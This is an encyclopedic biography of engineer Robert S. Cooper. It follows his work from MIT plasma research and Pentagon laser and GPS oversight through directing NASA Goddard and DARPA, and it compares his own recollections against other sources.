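# Robert S. Cooper: engineer, director of NASA Goddard and director of DARPA

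## Education, research at MIT and the Pentagon's laser and space programs, 1954–1975

Robert Shanklin Cooper (1932–2007) was an American electrical engineer who directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1976 to 1979 and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, from 1981 to 1985. He is best known for Strategic Computing, a ten-year DARPA program to build intelligent machines for military use, whose funding he secured. Earlier, he worked on plasma physics, missile defense and laser weapons, and he later said he had started the Global Positioning System (GPS).

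Much of what follows relies on Cooper's own memory. In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper*, the historian Arthur Norberg (1993) recorded his long account of these years two decades after most of the events. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the program, adds a short biography, but it quotes Cooper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
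| 1954 | Bachelor's degree, University of Iowa |
| 1958 | Master's degree, Ohio State University |
| 1963 | Doctorate in electrical engineering, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 1963 to 1966 or 1968 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| 1966 or 1968 to 1972 | Engineer and manager, MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| 1972–1975 | Assistant Director of Defense Research and Engineering, Pentagon |
| 1975–1979 | Goddard Space Flight Center: deputy director, then director from July 1976 |
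| 1979–1981 | Vice president for engineering, Satellite Business Systems |
| 1981–1985 | Director of DARPA; from 1984 also Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Technology |
| After 1985 | Atlantic Aerospace Electronics Corporation (chairman and chief executive in 1993) |

### DARPA and the Pentagon's research office

President Eisenhower created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. (The agency was called ARPA until 1972 and again for part of the 1990s.) Anthony Tether (2008), a later director, told Congress that its original mission was to prevent technological surprise. It pays universities and companies to do its research. Roland and Shiman write that in its early years the agency mostly restrained the armed services, which were full of schemes, including an Army plan for a moon base. During the 1960s it became a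 promoter, developing ideas far enough to show that they could work, then looking for a service or manufacturer to take them over.

In the early 1970s, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering oversaw the research programs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Cooper, who became one of the office's assistant directors, told Norberg that it had "absolute control" of research and procurement money. He remembered the director, John Foster, going through the entire budget line by line with twenty or more assistants.

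DARPA was separate from all this. Its head reported to Foster or, for a time, directly to the Secretary of Defense, who was too busy to give it any attention. Assistant directors who disliked a DARPA program could only plead with the agency's head, as Cooper did in his first dealings with DARPA. Cooper thought the agency's freedom accounted for both its best work and its "great defeats".

### Plasmas and warheads

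Cooper grew up in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and went to the state university on a baseball scholarship. He switched to an officer-training scholarship to concentrate on his studies and, as Roland and Shiman quote him, "to stay out of the Korean War". He then served two years in the Air Force and went to Ohio State on a Westinghouse fellowship.

Sources differ on what he studied there. Roland and Shiman say his master's degree was in biotechnology and that he worked on X-ray cinematography. NASA's official biography, *Dr. Robert S. Cooper*, and President Reagan's (1984) *Nomination of Robert S. Cooper To Be an Assistant Secretary of Defense* both list the degree as electrical engineering. These accounts could both be true if he worked on medical imaging in an engineering department, but the official biographies are the safer guide to the degree's formal title. He evidently considered medicine as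 a career, since Roland and Shiman report that he chose between it and engineering by flipping a coin, and went to MIT as a result.

He arrived there late in 1958 and began studying plasmas, gases so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. Physicists hoped to get power from nuclear fusion by heating a plasma and holding it inside a magnetic field. This seemed to require enormous machines, and Cooper and his colleagues were looking for ways to make them smaller, for example by heating the plasma with electron beams.

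A confined plasma tends to be unstable, and a small ripple at its edge can grow until the gas escapes. The equations that describe this growth are nonlinear, meaning that doubling a disturbance does not necessarily double its effect, and they mostly can't be solved by hand. Cooper solved them numerically on the mainframes then arriving on campus, the IBM 704, 709 and 7094, to see how and why instabilities developed. He finished his doctorate in 1963. This work came about twenty years before he began funding computer science, and he told Norberg that he had known few of the people in DARPA's computing office.

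The same physics applied to missile defense. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department, was working for DARPA on Project Defender, a study of how to stop ballistic missiles. A long-range missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, along with decoys and pieces of spent rocket. In a vacuum, a balloon and a warhead follow the same path, so a defender can't tell them apart by their motion. When an object enters the atmosphere at several kilometers a second, it heats the air into a plasma that surrounds it and trails behind it. Free electrons in the plasma scatter radio waves, so radar picks up an echo from the plasma as well as the object. A light decoy slows down at high altitude, while a heavy warhead keeps its speed into denser air, so their plasmas develop differently. Cooper's group used recorded echoes to work out which objects might carry a nuclear weapon and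 which were decoys or junk.

The recordings came from large radars on a Pacific atoll. In the interview, Cooper said that the magnetic tape ran at about seven kilometers a second, which is impossible for tape but is roughly the speed of a warhead re-entering the atmosphere. He or the transcriber probably confused the two speeds, which is a reason to be careful with the interview as a source.

It is unclear when Cooper moved to Lincoln. NASA lists him as an assistant professor from 1963 to 1966 and then at the laboratory for six years. The Reagan White House put the move in 1968, and Roland and Shiman also say that he gave up teaching that year, alienated by campus politics. By his own account, Cooper consulted at Lincoln for two or three years while still on the faculty, and his "center of gravity" shifted there as student unrest grew. NASA's six years may well include this part-time work,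 and he may have moved there full-time in 1968.

### Rival laser programs

While Cooper was at Lincoln, David Mann, the DARPA official who funded the re-entry work, urged him to take up lasers. DARPA had a classified program, Eighth Card, to make lasers powerful enough to serve as weapons. One candidate was the gas-dynamic laser. Any laser needs a material in which more molecules are in a high-energy state than in a lower one, so that light passing through gains more energy than it loses. A gas-dynamic laser achieves this by heating a gas and expanding it through nozzles at supersonic speed, which cools the gas so quickly that some molecules remain in the higher state. Lincoln chose not to build lasers itself, so Cooper worked first on the physics and then on how a weapon might use the beam.

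By 1972 enthusiasm for lasers had spread. Some people thought a very large one might shoot down ballistic missiles. The Army, Navy and Air Force each proposed a major laser program, and DARPA was already running one. Foster wanted someone in his own office to keep order among the programs and recruited Cooper, who took leave from Lincoln and started that August. Mann had told Cooper that if he was coming to Washington, he should work at DARPA.

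Cooper set up the High Energy Laser Review Group, with one member from each service and one from DARPA. The Air Force member was Colonel Don Lamberson, who went on to run that service's laser program for many years. The DARPA member was Ed Gerry, who had built lasers at the company Avco. The members argued about which programs ought to exist, and Cooper tried to coordinate the programs so that the services did not simply repeat DARPA's work. He had budget power over the services, because a program was settled once he and Foster agreed on it. He could only try to persuade DARPA, so where two efforts overlapped it was easier to make the service change. The only account of how well this worked is Cooper's own, and he claimed little beyond coordination.

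Cooper told Norberg that the laser effort grew for years and then shrank "when the promise of lasers as weapons was not realized". The services largely stopped investing in the technology, but DARPA continued. Cooper admitted to "probably too much optimism" at the start but gave no technical reasons for the failure.

A laser beam spreads as it travels, on each side of its center, by an angle of about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror that sends it. Carbon dioxide gas-dynamic lasers emit at about 10.6 micrometers, a long wavelength for a weapon. At a distance of 100 kilometers, the beam from a perfect mirror one meter across would cover a spot about 2.6 meters wide. A megawatt spread over that spot comes to about 19 watts per square centimeter, which is around 200 times as intense as bright sunlight but too weak to burn through metal quickly.

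A bigger mirror focuses the beam on a smaller spot, but it is heavy and hard to aim, and the crew must hold the beam on one patch of a moving target. In the atmosphere, the air also absorbs part of the beam, warms up and spreads the rest, and more power makes this worse. Cooper did not say how much each difficulty influenced the services' decisions. In *This Week in Defense News Interview*, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (2012), a Washington think tank, said that decades of spending on lasers and microwave beams had failed to deliver, but it also thought several such weapons were at last nearly ready.

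### Military space programs and the origin of GPS

Soon after Cooper arrived, Foster told him that lasers were not enough to fill his time and gave him the military space programs as well. Cooper protested that he was "not a space guy". By his own account, he worked sixteen-hour days and spent the second eight hours learning the field. Part of the job was to coordinate with NASA, and the hardest issue was the space shuttle. President Nixon had ordered the Defense Department to take part in the program, but Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger did not want to pay for it. Cooper and NASA's deputy administrator, George Low, worked together on the dispute, and Low later recruited him to Goddard. According to NASA, Cooper received a Defense Department award for meritorious civilian service in 1975.

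Cooper's largest claim about these years, made to Norberg, was "I started the GPS program." He also called it the department's first joint program that really worked.

GPS satellites broadcast their positions and the time, kept by atomic clocks. A receiver turns each signal's delay into a distance. Its own cheap clock is off by an unknown amount, so it needs four equations, one from each of four satellites, to find its three coordinates and the clock error.

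Most of these ideas predated Cooper's time in Washington. The Naval Research Laboratory began a satellite navigation program called Timation in 1964, and the Air Force began studying a rival, Project 621B, the same year. According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the four services set up a joint steering group in 1968, and the general design had come together by 1972, the year Cooper took his post.

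The two competing projects still had to become one approved program, and this happened during Cooper's tenure. Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements ordered the merger on 17 April 1973. *NAVSTAR*, a paper Bradford Parkinson wrote as the Air Force colonel in charge, gives that date, and the program office's own plan, Navstar JPO (1974), cites a Clements memo of the same day. In August a Pentagon review board turned down Parkinson's first proposal, which was essentially 621B. He and his staff reworked it over the Labor Day weekend, and Clements approved the new version on 22 December.

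In Parkinson's telling the sponsor throughout was Malcolm Currie, who succeeded Foster as Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Parkinson and Stephen Powers, in a two-part history for GPS World, describe an afternoon early in 1973 when Currie, newly appointed, went through the whole scheme with Parkinson in a cubicle in Los Angeles. Currie chaired the August review too, and afterwards told Parkinson to "take the best ideas, come in with a new proposal", as Parkinson recalled in Aerospace America. (Cooper remembered Foster leaving about halfway through his own three years. If Currie was in place by the spring of 1973, the change came within Cooper's first year.)

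Parkinson's own reputation is at stake in his account, and Richard Easton disputes much of it. In *Was GPS invented at “Lonely Halls”?*, Easton argues that the design owed more to Timation, the program of his father, Roger Easton, than to anything Parkinson's staff decided that weekend. He points out that a 1971 Timation plan already showed an aircraft receiving signals from four satellites. The two sides agree on very little, so it is significant that neither gives Cooper the founding role. Parkinson and Powers (2010), in *Part 2* of their history, name Currie, Foster and several colonels among the program's key supporters in the Pentagon, but not Cooper.

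"Started" is therefore too strong if taken literally. The program did win approval while Cooper was the assistant director responsible for military space, and he may have meant that. Given his job, he may also have helped prepare Clements's order, but none of these histories mentions it.

Cooper's part in a slightly later decision is better documented. In 1974 the Navy sought money to upgrade the signals of Transit, its older navigation system, so that they could track test flights of the Trident missile. Parkinson and two colleagues proposed using GPS instead, with the missile picking up the GPS signals and relaying them to the ground on a shifted frequency. Parkinson and Powers write that after three briefings, "Dr. Bob Cooper of the DoD" chose GPS. This is almost certainly the same man, since the name and the job both fit. His decision moved $66 million from the Navy to the GPS program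 and added two satellites to the four that Parkinson had planned for testing, which had included no spares. Parkinson and Powers call the benefit to the program enormous. *GPS 50th for ICG* (Parkinson, 2023), a set of slides marking 50 years since the program's approval, still lists a "Dr. Bob Cooper" among those the program had depended on.

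## Managing Goddard Space Flight Center and two companies

Cooper stayed at Goddard until 1979, then spent two years as an executive of Satellite Business Systems, a new communications company. After his four years at DARPA, he held a management job at the defense contractor Atlantic Aerospace Electronics.

### Taking over Goddard

Goddard, in Greenbelt, Maryland, builds and operates many of NASA's scientific satellites. In the 1970s it also managed the Delta rocket and the ground stations that tracked spacecraft. Cooper had not planned to go there. His three years at the Pentagon were up, and he expected to return to Lincoln Laboratory or teach at MIT. But Malcolm Currie told George Low at NASA that Cooper was leaving, and Low immediately called Cooper.

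Cooper told Norberg that Low had called Goddard "a sleepy backwater in the space program", blamed its leadership and wanted someone to shake it hard. Cooper answered that he wasn't interested but would take a look. He changed his mind after what he called "an agonizing period", because of the abilities he saw at the center.

The center already had a director, John Clark, who had held the post for eight or nine years. "Everybody loved him," Cooper said, and many of the staff resented the newcomer replacing him. NASA's leaders did not want to throw Clark out, so they brought Cooper in as deputy. Over six to nine months, Cooper took over the director's functions one by one, until Clark could "bow out gracefully". The center's newsletter, *Goddard View* (2007), lists Cooper as director from 1975, a year before he formally took the title, which roughly fits his own account.

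To change Goddard's culture, Cooper picked five of the brightest young people he could find in the lower ranks and moved them into the director's office. He controlled both the technical and the administrative work through them. One of the five was Chuck Buffalano, a physicist with a Yale doctorate, whom he later took to DARPA as a deputy.

A director normally learns about projects from the heads of large divisions, who have an incentive to make their own work look good. Assistants who answer only to the director can give him a second opinion. The drawback is that juniors who don't have to deliver the result overrule experienced managers. Cooper did not tell Norberg how Goddard's managers reacted to this arrangement.

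It is also doubtful how sleepy the center really was. In 1978 alone it had several major launches:

- The International Ultraviolet Explorer, an orbiting telescope built with European partners, went up in January and worked until 1996.
- Landsat 3, which photographed the Earth's surface, followed in March.
- ISEE-3 left in August to study the solar wind and became the first spacecraft to circle the point between the Earth and the Sun where their gravity allows a probe to keep pace with the Earth.
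- Nimbus 7, launched in October, carried an instrument that later mapped the Antarctic ozone hole.

Spacecraft like these take years to design and build, so most of the credit for them belongs to Clark's time. They are weak evidence of how well Cooper led, and they fit poorly with Low's opinion. But Low may have been thinking of new ideas rather than launches, since a center can fly its old projects well while starting few new ones.

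There is little record of what Cooper changed at Goddard, and only his own word supports the claim that the center needed "renovation" and got it. Norberg, who was researching DARPA's influence on computer science, set Goddard aside as too big a story for one morning. NASA's official biography lists dates and honors but doesn't assess his work.

### The Massively Parallel Processor

Cooper talked at some length about one Goddard project because it shaped his ideas about computers. He thought NASA was "terrible" at using advanced technology, and he wanted it to use modern microchips. He persuaded NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, to give the center a discretionary research budget of $50 million. If he meant $50 million a year, that was more than one percent of NASA's whole budget, so the figure may be inaccurate.

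David Schaefer, an engineer at Goddard, had been building devices that computed with light instead of electric currents. Cooper persuaded him to drop them and design a large computer made of many small processors. As Cooper remembered it, Goddard's weather researchers needed far more computing power, and the machine Cray Research was offering them was inadequate. (He named the Cray-1S, but Cray introduced that model in 1979 and was selling the original Cray-1 in 1977.) Satellite images were at least as important a reason for the project, since new sensors were about to send down more of them than ordinary computers could process.

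The result was the Massively Parallel Processor, which Goodyear Aerospace built. It had 16,384 simple processors in a square grid, 128 on each side. Each had 1,024 bits of memory and worked on one bit at a time. A central controller sent all the processors the same instruction, and they carried it out simultaneously, each on its own data.

This design suits images because each processor can handle one point of the picture. To find coastlines, every processor fetches the brightness of the point next to its own and subtracts one value from the other. The difference is near zero over open water and large where water meets land, so one round of subtraction shows the whole coast in that part of the picture.

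Each processor needed about 25 clock steps to add two eight-bit numbers. At ten million steps a second, one addition took 2.5 microseconds, which was slow even then, but the 16,384 processors together could do more than six billion additions a second. The design was less efficient when different points needed different calculations. If land required one calculation and water another, the controller had to send out the two sets of instructions in turn, and the processors handling water sat idle while those handling land worked.

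Goddard's machine had far more processors than any computer before it, but it wasn't the "first large parallel processing machine", as Cooper called it. ILLIAC IV, a computer with 64 much more powerful processors, had been at NASA's Ames center in California since 1972, and DARPA had paid for it.

The dates show how long it took.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event | Cooper's job |
|---|---|---|---|
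| January 1977 | Project wins approval within a week | | Director of Goddard |
| December 1979 | Goodyear Aerospace gets the contract to build the machine | Almost three years | Vice president, Satellite Business Systems |
| 2 May 1983 | Goodyear delivers it to Goddard | Three years and about five months | Director of DARPA |

Roland and Shiman say the wait for the contract was "almost two years", but by these dates it was nearly three. They may have counted from a later step, such as the formal request for bids. The contract came roughly six months after Cooper left Goddard, and the machine arrived more than six years after its approval.

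Cooper remembered faster progress. He told Norberg that within a year and a half Schaefer had designed the microprocessor and "had it implemented", settled the basic architecture and worked out how to program the machine. That would be the middle of 1978. The design and perhaps a trial chip could have been ready by then, but Goodyear did not yet have a contract to build the computer.

Cooper called it "a real eye opener" that one engineer with a small group could design such a machine so easily. He became convinced that many cheap chips working together could provide computing power that would otherwise require a very expensive computer, and he later gave parallel machines more weight in DARPA's plans than his computing chief might have.

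The other lesson was that buying a computer slowly can use up the advantage that justified it, whereas buying a bridge or a building slowly mostly just delays it. The technical decision took a week, but the contract took almost three years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years in this period, so a computer that kept to the chips of 1977 would have arrived six years later with about an eighth as many transistors per chip as the newest ones.

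### Satellite Business Systems

Cooper left Goddard in June 1979 because he needed money. He told Norberg that he had used up his savings because government pay was "a pittance", that his marriage was breaking up and that his children were about to start college. Bob Evans, an IBM executive who had led the development of the System/360 computers, heard that Cooper was looking for a job and made him a very good offer.

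The company, Satellite Business Systems, was a partnership of IBM, the satellite operator Comsat and the insurer Aetna Life & Casualty. Each partner put in about $200 million, by Cooper's account. John McLucas, a former Secretary of the Air Force whom Cooper knew from the Pentagon, represented Comsat and supported Cooper's appointment. Cooper said Aetna's representative was "along for the ride" in almost all the decisions.

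The partners wanted to sell large companies a private digital network, mainly for data. Most long-distance lines at the time were built for speech, so computers had to convert data into tones to send it, which limited them to a few thousand bits a second. With the new service, a customer would have a dish antenna at each of its main sites. The dish would send digital signals to a satellite, which would relay them to the customer's other sites, bypassing AT&T's long-distance network. Many stations could share one satellite channel by sending short bursts in turn.

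The satellites used the Ku band, radio frequencies of about 12 to 14 gigahertz. Most earlier communications satellites sent their signals down at about 4 gigahertz. Tripling the frequency cuts the wavelength to a third, so a dish a third as wide can pick out a satellite equally well. The smaller dish is much easier to put on an office roof. Telephone companies also used the lower frequencies for their microwave towers, which made interference likely in cities. But heavy rain absorbs more of a Ku-band signal.

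When Cooper arrived, the company was about three years old and behind its business plan. The partners had decided to replace the president and the vice presidents for engineering and marketing, and Cooper took over engineering.

His worst problem was the amplifiers. A satellite receives a very faint signal and has to strengthen it enormously before sending it back. The usual device was a travelling-wave tube, in which a beam of electrons runs down the middle of a wire coil inside a vacuum. The radio signal travels around the coil, which slows its forward motion to about the speed of the beam. This lets the electrons transfer energy to the signal and strengthen it. Any dirt or stray gas in the tube can spoil the vacuum or damage the part that emits the electrons, and nobody could replace a tube in orbit.

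No American company made such tubes for the Ku band, so Satellite Business Systems chose a German firm, one of two European suppliers. The test batch was contaminated, and the makers could not find the source. Satellite Business Systems bought 25 tubes to get six that qualified for the first satellite. Cooper helped the Germans manage the recovery and estimated that he crossed the Atlantic about thirty times on Concorde. The Canadian-American satellite Hermes had used the Ku band in 1976 and a European test satellite had used it in 1978, which may be why the suppliers were European. Cooper was therefore mistaken when he explained the trouble by saying that this was the first Ku-band satellite ever built.

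The first satellite went into orbit in November 1980. By Cooper's account, within a little over two years the company also had a ground station at Comsat's laboratories, a control system in McLean, Virginia, and 17 earth stations at customers' sites. When Norberg asked why the new team had succeeded where the old one had not, Cooper said that "a lot more money was put in" and that they had hired many people very quickly and worked 18-hour days. He remembered this lasting two and a half years, but he left Goddard in June 1979 and was back at the Pentagon in June 1981, so it lasted two years at most.

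He left when the development work was nearly finished and the company was turning mainly to operating the network, which interested him less. He had been prepared to stay because senior managers were to receive a share of the profits, but there were no profits. In 1985 IBM agreed to hand the business over to MCI, a long-distance telephone company that competed with AT&T, in return for MCI stock.

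This failure was due to too few companies wanting to buy the service, not to Cooper's engineering. The satellites worked, but they were about 36,000 kilometers up, so a signal took a quarter of a second to go up and come down, and a question and its answer took half a second. Callers found this delay annoying, and it could slow computers badly. A computer that sends a block of 8,000 bits and then waits for confirmation before sending the next can manage only about 16,000 bits a second, even on a link that could carry a hundred times as much. Engineers could get around this by letting the computer send many blocks before waiting, but customers' existing software often did not work that way.

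### Atlantic Aerospace Electronics

Atlantic Aerospace Electronics was founded in 1985, according to Aviation Week's *Titan acquires Atlantic Aerospace Electronics* and a company profile by the trade site Semiconductor Engineering. Cooper left DARPA that year and was probably a founder, but it is unclear who started the company with him or where the money came from.

The company's customers were mainly the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. According to Semiconductor Engineering, it began with electronic warfare, specialized antennas, radio communications, radar, and image and signal processing. The business database Inknowvation also lists artificial intelligence software, and lists the company's locations as Boston and Washington. Its Washington-area office was in Greenbelt, the same town as Goddard.

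Titan Technologies and Information Systems' *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (1999) is a better guide to the firm's business in the late 1990s. Under this contract, a subsidiary of the Titan Corporation, a San Diego defense company, bought the firm in July 1999. Titan agreed to pay $18 million in cash, less expenses, and up to $3 million more if particular work came in over the next three years. The largest part of the extra money, $1.7 million, depended on Navy orders for cabinets of electronics called the WSQ-9, which the firm made. Another $1 million depended on $10 million of contracts for a technical demonstration.

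The smaller conditions reveal more about what the firm could do. Titan would pay $100,000 if the firm won $2.5 million of work on antennas using artificial magnetic conductors. An ordinary metal sheet inverts the radio waves it reflects, so the reflection cancels most of the signal from an antenna lying flat against it. An artificial magnetic conductor is a patterned surface that reflects waves of certain frequencies without inverting them, which allows a much thinner antenna. The last $200,000 depended on royalties from QuesTec, a company that used video cameras to track baseball pitches. The license presumably covered image-tracking software, and the firm also needed image-tracking skills for its military work.

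The deal valued Atlantic Aerospace as a small contractor, and nothing suggests it was ever more than that. A group of principal stockholders held 1,290,800 shares, more than half of the common stock, and had committed to vote for the sale. The published copy of the agreement omits their names, so Cooper's share of the money is unknown.

He seems to have stayed on after the sale, since the National Research Council's *Appendix B Biographical Sketches of Committee Members* (2001) still describes him as president and chief executive. The business he had sold appears to have shrunk. Government Contracts Won, a website that compiles federal contract records, lists nine defense contracts worth about $5.1 million for the Greenbelt office in 2000 and two worth about $655,000 in 2006, though some of the work may have moved to other parts of Titan. In June 2005 L-3 Communications, a larger contractor,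 agreed to buy Titan for about $2.65 billion including debt, according to Space Daily's *L-3 Announces Agreement To Buy Titan Corp For $2.6 Billion* (2005).

Cooper also sat on the boards of other technology companies, including Kendall Square Research, which built parallel supercomputers near Boston. In September 1993 he told Norberg admiringly that the company produced a completely new supercomputer every 18 months with about 15 people. Within months the company had to restate its revenue, and in 1994 it stopped making computers.

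### Advisory work and death

In 1986, soon after he left government, Cooper criticized the investigation of the *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. "They're running it like a lawyer would run it," he said, according to his Washington Post obituary, which NASA quoted. "They're looking for a smoking gun." The commission's chairman, William Rogers, was a lawyer, but the criticism was only partly fair. The commission traced the accident to a single failed joint in a booster rocket, but it also examined at length how NASA had approved the launch.

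Fifteen years later Cooper served on the National Research Council committee that reviewed the Defense Department's research on aircraft, space and information systems. Its chair, MIT aeronautics professor Eugene Covert, had been a member of the commission. SourceWatch's *Robert S. Cooper*, a weak source, also lists him as a 2001 member of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Cooper died of prostate cancer at his home in Easton, Maryland, on 2 July 2007, aged 75. Patricia Sullivan's obituary appeared in the Post eight days later, and Goddard's newsletter reprinted part of it. One of his sons described him there as "an engineer's engineer", more interested in solutions than in following a political line. In his spare time he sailed, flew small aircraft and renovated townhouses on Capitol Hill.

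## Running DARPA, 1981–1985

### Two posts at the Pentagon

Cooper's satellite network was nearly finished when Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. Richard DeLauer, the new Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, had met Cooper while an executive at TRW, an aerospace company building a large laser for DARPA. Cooper told Norberg that DeLauer telephoned and asked him to run the department's research. When Cooper said maybe, DeLauer offered him DARPA as well, since this would "save me a slot", and Cooper accepted on that condition. He returned to the Pentagon in June and became DARPA's director in July. According to Roland and Shiman, he agreed to serve four years in what he called "the best engineering job in the world".

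In the other job, he supervised the research of the Army, Navy and Air Force, from basic science to early prototypes. DeLauer's principal deputy, James Wade, handled later development and purchasing. During the 1970s, Cooper had overseen the services' programs but could only plead with DARPA. Now he had authority over both and could decide how their work fitted together.

DeLauer wanted someone in this role because the administration meant to double the defense budget. The services were about to order many new weapons, which would stay in use for decades, so it mattered what technology went into them. Cooper's deputy for this work was Don Lamberson, the Air Force officer from his old laser group, who was by now a general. With a small staff, they went through the weapons the services planned to buy over the next ten years or so. They pressed the designers to say which new technologies each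 weapon could use and how to leave room for them. Candidates included guided bombs, stealth, and better computers for ships and cockpits.

Reagan nominated Cooper as Assistant Secretary for Research and Technology on 6 April 1984, and called it "a new position". Cooper remembered being an assistant secretary of defense throughout this period, and Roland and Shiman also describe him as one from the start, but he had probably done the work for almost three years as one of DeLauer's deputies. The new position carried a higher rank and required the Senate's approval, but there is little sign that his duties changed. He remained director of DARPA.

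DARPA had a small staff for the money it spent. Roland and Shiman put its 1981 budget at $576.2 million and its staff at 147, about half of them program managers, who chose and supervised the research contracts. Each program manager controlled about $7.7 million on average. That was 150 times the Defense Department's budget per person, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because most of the department's three million people were soldiers and others who had no contracts to award. DARPA had less than 4 percent of the department's $15.3 billion research and development budget, so it depended on the military services to put its ideas into use.

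### Why proven research went unused

Cooper told Norberg that the pipeline of new technology was "absolutely choked" in 1981, and he blamed the way the services ran their projects. The officer in charge of a new tank or spacecraft had complete authority over it. He was safe if he chose familiar parts and the result was mediocre, but choosing a new part that failed could end his career. Officers therefore had good reason to avoid new technology, even when the department as a whole would have gained from it. Cooper called this arrangement a "one man monarchy" and preferred to have a larger group choose a project's goals and technology, as he believed the Japanese did.

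Cooper wanted DARPA to combine several new technologies in a working system and demonstrate it, which could cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. More laboratory research would not have helped much, because officers choosing parts for a fighter know that a chip that works on a laboratory bench may still fail in the aircraft. Cooper also wanted to give the contracts to defense manufacturers such as Rockwell and Raytheon, which would learn to make the new technology and then have a commercial reason to offer it to the services. About half of DARPA's budget went to industry, compared with at least 80 percent of NASA's, and Roland and Shiman say he wanted DARPA to work more closely with companies.

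Large demonstrations predated Cooper's tenure. He credited George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, and William Perry, DeLauer's predecessor, with understanding the need for them. An article for DARPA's 25th anniversary, *Technology and the military*, describes the agency's growth from an arbiter of funding into a "full-fledged project development organization".

According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper complained that the military services and companies left DARPA to pay for expensive development until no risk remained. His remedy was to demonstrate technologies, which makes them easier for a service to adopt but could worsen the problem by rewarding the service for waiting.

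### Control inside the agency

Cooper divided DARPA's research offices between two deputies. Charles Buffalano, his former assistant at Goddard, supervised basic research and computing. Larry Lynn, an old colleague from Lincoln Laboratory, supervised the large demonstrations and the offices whose work was closer to military use, including lasers.

The deputies enforced a new rule that every project, even in basic research, must have what Cooper called a "pin thread of logic" from the work to a military capability that would make a real difference. Someone studying gallium arsenide crystals, for example, might argue that purer crystals would make chips cheaper, which would allow a radar with a thousand small transmitters, which would let a fighter find its targets sooner. Program managers had to put more of this reasoning into the orders that released their money.

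Cooper was partly restoring Heilmeier's methods. Heilmeier told DARPA that he had read and commented on all of these orders, a habit that some of his predecessors had dropped. Robert Fossum, who served between Heilmeier and Cooper, was more relaxed. In his interview with DARPA (2007), he said he gave his staff plenty of independence and would have found it presumptuous to direct the details of their work. But Fossum also turned down projects that merely improved existing weapons, and he said real military needs had driven the agency's research. Cooper's main change was probably to make managers write down their reasons and defend them.

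By Cooper's account, the office directors had run "little fiefdoms" that hardly communicated, and they and the program managers "resisted a lot". Their objection was reasonable, because nobody may know early on what research will be good for, and a manager who has to name a use will invent one. But writing out the argument can expose a missing step before the agency has spent much money. The worst of these disputes was with the computing office, over Strategic Computing.

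It is not clear how much of this Cooper managed himself. Lynn told DARPA (2006) that Cooper "tended to work the outside of DARPA and leave the inside to me". Roland and Shiman say that Buffalano did not join the agency until April 1984, although he had helped with its plans earlier. The two-deputy arrangement Cooper described therefore covers only about the last 15 months of his term.

When Norberg suggested that Cooper's praise for the process might be self-serving, Cooper answered that most people who looked at DARPA's results from those years would find them extremely productive. He said the process was still in use in 1993. Cooper may have had some lasting influence, since two of his managers, Lynn and Anthony Tether, later ran the agency. Lynn ran it from 1995 to 1998, and Tether told DARPA that he had headed its Strategic Technology Office under Cooper. Lynn joked that both of them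 had a reputation for micromanagement.

Lynn had reasons to be kind about these years, since he was Cooper's friend and the two founded a company with Buffalano, presumably Atlantic Aerospace, when they left DARPA. He called himself and Cooper "a good team", but he also remembered programs from the early 1980s that cost too much or worked too poorly for the services to adopt.

The worst case Lynn named was Teal Ruby, a satellite telescope with about 150,000 detectors for tracking cruise missiles. It began in the 1970s as a $20 million contract, but its cost had passed $200 million by the time he and Cooper arrived. Lynn had already tried to cancel it from his previous job at the Pentagon, and Cooper agreed with him. Lynn said they kept it because DARPA had already spent so much. But they couldn't recover that money either way, so they should have considered only whether the finished telescope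 would be worth the remaining cost. The program ended without a launch after costing about $500 million.

Amber, a small unmanned aircraft that could stay in the air for very long periods, did what DARPA wanted. But the armed forces still preferred piloted aircraft, and only the intelligence agencies bought a few of a later version. The design led to the Predator, which came into demand after it proved useful in the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. DARPA also set out to reduce the price of a GPS receiver from about $100,000 to $5,000. It got to around $10,000, Lynn recalled, and the price fell further when demand from the Gulf War of 1991 brought mass production.

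### Gallium arsenide, stealth and the X-29

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor in which electrons move several times as easily as in silicon, so it suits very fast chips and amplifiers for microwaves, the short radio waves that radars use. It also withstands radiation better. But the crystals are brittle and expensive, and the chips are harder to make. Fossum thought DARPA should mostly leave silicon to industry, which could spend twenty times as much, and work on gallium arsenide because of its military advantages.

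Scientists had studied the material for years, so Cooper paid for pilot factories at Rockwell and elsewhere to learn how to produce it in quantity. Roland and Shiman describe a DARPA plan from May 1983 under which each production line would make 100 wafers a week. By 1987 the chips were to have 6,000 components for logic and 16,000 bytes of memory. DARPA transferred this work to the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1984.

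Gallium arsenide had little success in computing, because silicon chips kept improving and were much cheaper. It did far better in radar. Cooper also funded Raytheon's work on transmit-receive modules, small units that each send and amplify signals for one part of an antenna. A radar can steer its beam without moving the antenna by shifting the timing of the signal slightly from one module to the next. A fighter's radar needs more than a thousand modules, so they have to be cheap and nearly identical. Fighters such as the F-22 later used radars of this kind, and gallium arsenide amplifiers went into huge numbers of mobile phones. Cooper's factories were only partly responsible for this, because later military programs paid for much of the development in between.

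Stealth aircraft were a greater success, but most of the early work was done before he became director. According to DARPA, it began after Malcolm Currie, then Cooper's boss, complained that the department's research was not innovative enough and asked for radical ideas. DARPA asked five aircraft companies how faint an aircraft's radar echo would have to be to escape detection, and whether they could build such an aircraft.

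An aircraft's radar echo had to be extremely faint to make it much harder to detect. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. To halve the range at which a radar detects it, an aircraft must reflect only a sixteenth as much, and to cut the range to a tenth, only a ten-thousandth as much, so small improvements to ordinary designs were almost useless.

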